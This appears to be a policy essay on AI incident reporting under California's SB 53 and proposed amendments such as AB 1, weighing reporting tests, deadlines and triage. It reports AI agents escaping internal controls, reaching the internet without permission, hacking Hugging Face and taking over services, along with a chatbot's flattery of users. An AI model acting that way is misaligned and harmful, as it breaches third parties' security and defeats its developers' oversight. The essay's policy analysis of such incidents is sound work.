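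The cause of harm is also harder to work out when AI is involved. A crashed car's data recorder could show that the ignition was in the wrong position. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the fault may lie in the model, the customer's instructions or another company's software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have the full documentation and system access needed to diagnose such problems, which outsiders usually lack. Harm from a chatbot's flattery is even harder to trace, because it happens through people's own decisions. A man who lost his savings on a business idea that a chatbot praised might have invested anyway.

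Popular models will also attract more complaints because more people use them. NHTSA can divide complaints by the number of cars built, but state AI offices don't routinely receive usage figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies this as a basic problem with raw incident counts and recommends estimating exposure separately from harm. Comparing shares of reports, as drug regulators do, avoids part of the problem. Analysts would still have to decide whether a failure that recurs in thousands of conversations is one incident or thousands, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question.

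AI should be easier to investigate than cars in one respect, because AI developers often keep detailed logs, whereas GM couldn't review every journey its customers had made. Developers can learn what to search for from one good report, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's July announcement. A reporting office might therefore need far fewer reports than NHTSA did, provided it could get the developer to search its logs. The AI Office can demand information from a model's provider, but SB 53 doesn't appear to give Cal OES a similar power.

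## Proposals to widen what must and may be reported

Only the legislature can widen SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI, Governor Newsom, several legislators and outside researchers have suggested changes, most of which would add duties for developers. A wider definition would also help outsiders, whose reports must meet the same definition. But only the work on triage, or deciding which reports to read first, directly addresses whether anyone reads their reports.

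| Proposal | Current rule | Change for developers | Change for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, August 21 | Each developer decides in its own framework how to monitor models during training and testing | They must watch for intrusions into other organizations | None directly |
| Governor's order, September 18, and state report, November 18 | Loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone | They must report more kinds of incident | They may report the same kinds |
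| ASSURE Act (AB 1), December 7 | As above, with deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | They must report more incidents, within 24 hours or one hour | They may report more, and Cal OES could order a developer to disclose information |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, December 7 | Developers need not publish how they use computing power | They must publish monthly figures | They can read the figures, but gain no new way to report |
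| Arnold and Llerena's test, July | An event must fit one of four categories | They must report whatever would change the understanding of risk | They may report near misses and perhaps tendencies |
| Carnegie report on triage, November 10 | Cal OES may leave public reports unread | None | Staff might read the strongest reports first |

### OpenAI's request

A month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law that it had lobbied against the year before. It wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while they are still in training or evaluation. OpenAI defines such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web. It also wants stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around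 internal controls.

The word "could" covers near misses, but the definition is otherwise narrow. It includes the Hugging Face breach but not a model that copies its own weights to a rented server or forges an approval on its developer's network, because neither act breaks into a third party's systems. It would also exclude the agents that OpenAI's staff saw getting online in late May, unless they threatened someone else's data. It might even exclude the hijacking of a German website that month, since an agent can take over a public page without exposing anything confidential.

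A duty to monitor would not require companies to report what they find. It would still be useful, because a company that doesn't monitor its systems may not discover incidents, as Anthropic's January incident showed. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive asked for a more direct measure, a law requiring AI companies to disclose their agents' hacks.

Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI says its tighter controls took "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power, and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established firms, because smaller ones would need the same teams, technology and review committees. He added that the protections may still be necessary. OpenAI also warned in a 2025 letter to Newsom that young companies often can't absorb the costs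 that large ones can.

SB 53's threshold already excludes most small companies. Reaching it would take ten thousand fast chips about 116 days and cost about $56 million, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. A company that can pay this could fill in a four-item form, though it might struggle to pay for a permanent monitoring team. The "moat" objection is therefore reasonable against OpenAI's request but weak against wider reporting.

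Some observers also question OpenAI's sincerity. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research there, wrote that some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year ago. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The narrow definition is a better reason for suspicion than the company's history, because it leaves out misbehavior inside the company that outsiders cannot see.

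### Loss of control without an injury

Newsom's order gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until November 16 to recommend, among other things, how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Nine days before the order, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reported that Senator Wiener, SB 53's author, considered the law's failure to cover the OpenAI breach a mistake.

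The resulting state report came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations that include wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. The list does not define the new reportable incidents.

The value of removing the injury requirement will depend mostly on how legislators define "loss of control". While the term remains undefined, the requirement at least keeps the category small. If legislators deleted the requirement without defining the term, a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could still switch off, and a critic could reply that the agent was out of control as soon as it ignored an instruction. A usable definition would name observable events, such as a model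 getting network access that its developer had denied it, or continuing to act after a command to stop.

AB 1, summarized in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), would change incident reporting more than any other December bill. It would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the summer's loss-of-control events. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or tell an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

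The bill would also expand the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The bill would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, instead of one with more than $500 million in revenue. This would probably extend SB 53's penalties to start-ups that spend heavily but have little revenue.

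The 24-hour deadline strengthens the industry's old complaint that companies won't know the facts in time. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time in many cases, including events like the Hugging Face breach. Where a quick report would interfere with fixing the problem, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report later. A 24-hour deadline is compatible with this two-step approach if the first report is short, and SB 53's four items are short enough. Fast reporting is most valuable when a victim doesn't know who attacked it, as Hugging Face didn't until July 20.

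AB 1 would probably help outsiders most by giving Cal OES a new power to issue emergency orders, which could make a developer disclose information relevant to a critical safety incident. If the engineer at the water plant sent in her two logs, Cal OES might order Larkfield to hand over its own. But Cal OES may first have to decide that a critical safety incident has occurred, and it may need Larkfield's logs to do so.

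AB 1 would also strengthen whistleblower protections. Covering contractors would be the most useful step, because outside testers have no such protections under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't include a duty for Cal OES to read reports from the public.

The other AI safety bills introduced that day mostly concern the pace of development. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require monthly reports on how much computing power companies devote to safety and how much to new capabilities, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). One of Senator Jerry McNerney's bills seeks to pause work on models that improve themselves, and another would put AI development under continuous oversight by outside evaluators, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills*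 (2026).

AB 1 would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. They could notice cheating or concealment that never becomes an incident, but the state would learn of it only if the evaluators were required to report it.

### A test based on what the government would learn

Arnold and Llerena would make information reportable if it is likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if they caused no harm. Deception would be sufficient, but no longer necessary, to make an event reportable. This is the widest of the proposals and the only one that might cover a model that flatters its users.

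The test is weak because neither a developer nor an outsider knows exactly what the government already knows. A company could keep quiet about an event and later say it had assumed the government was familiar with the behavior. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency a narrow power to make rules, so that it could publish a list of reportable events, add to it after a surprise, and remove types of event that it has come to understand. An entry such as "an agent reached the internet without permission" would be much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", though companies may object to a list that keeps changing.

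The Hugging Face breach would clearly have been reportable under this test, and nobody would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. More importantly, the duty to report would have started earlier. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents getting online, which was unexpected and showed a security failure. With SB 53's 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by about June 10, roughly a month before the attack.

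A faster deadline alone would have made much less difference. If a 24-hour deadline had started on July 20, when OpenAI connected its models to the attack, the report would have been due on July 21, the day the company told the public anyway. If it had started on July 5, when responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, the report would have been due on July 6, one day before testing resumed. An emergency order could in theory have kept the test from restarting, but someone at Cal OES would have had to read the report and recognize its importance within a day.

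The May sighting also shows why the general test needs specific rules. People are unlikely to report an event as informative if they don't see why it matters, as OpenAI's leaders didn't on July 5. Under a rule about unauthorized internet access, the staff who saw the agents online would only have needed to recognize what had happened.

Hugging Face would also have had a way to report the attack on July 16, provided the rule accepted reports from organizations that couldn't name the model.

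The flattering ChatGPT update is harder to classify. The flattery didn't involve a dangerous ability, but OpenAI hadn't intended it, and it showed that a fault obvious to users could get through the company's checks. In April 2025, an explanation of how that happened would probably have taught the government something, so the update was arguably reportable under Arnold and Llerena's test. It would probably not be reportable under AB 1, because OpenAI was able to withdraw it.

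Applying the test to flattery would help users less than the government. Users noticed the flattery almost immediately, so the thousandth complaint would have added little to anyone's understanding of the risk. But car and drug regulators find patterns by comparing many similar reports. The test is therefore a good way to decide what developers must explain in detail, but a poor reason to reject repeated complaints from the public.

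### Testing less and leaking more

Wider reporting could give companies a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. They would also let companies combine and anonymize their reports, to avoid punishing those that look hardest. METR and other evaluators have argued that periodic summaries save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

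AB 1 would do part of this by requiring developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. SB 53 requires summaries only of assessments that a company has chosen to make.

Periodic summaries would suit the flattery case better than incident reports. A developer could give the model version, the dates, how it noticed the problem and what it changed. Anonymous summaries would be less useful for comparing models, so it would be better for companies to give the names to the agency, which would publish only totals.

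An early report may also contain details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown flaw in internal software, and a report written the next day might have described the flaw before anyone had fixed it. The public-records exemption keeps such a report from journalists, but someone could still steal it by breaking into the agency's systems. A short first notice reduces this risk because the technical details can wait until there is a fix.

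Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules but also more sharing, including with the federal government, close allies and companies that use vulnerable software. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but companies can't protect themselves against a flaw they haven't heard of.

### More reports to read

A wider definition would also bring in more reports, some of them weak. According to Focal News, Bonta has said that OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, Cal OES would receive 800, or about 15 a week. A small team should be able to handle that, given that NASA receives more than 10,000 aviation reports a month. Arnold and Llerena would also use short forms for most events and ask for detailed accounts only in a narrower set of cases.

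The number of reports from the public is harder to predict, which makes triage more important. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early decisions about triage to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also say the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Cal OES could improve triage without a new law. For example, staff could first read the reports that come with a saved log or transcript, then group the rest by model and type of failure. They would read the water plant engineer's report early and would at least count a complaint about a flattering chatbot.

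Some contributors to the Carnegie report now have a stake in these decisions. Two members of its writing group have moved, Michael Chen to Cal OES and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before taking these jobs, so the moves are a reason to compare the report's advice with other views but not to dismiss it.

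Triage takes staff time, and the December bills would give Cal OES a lot of other work. Under Becker's bill alone, the office would review and adjust limits on AI companies' use of computing power every quarter. If reading the public's reports remains optional, the office will probably cut back on it first. Legislators could prevent this with a short amendment requiring Cal OES to review the reports, or at least count them, but none of the December bills appears to include such a requirement.
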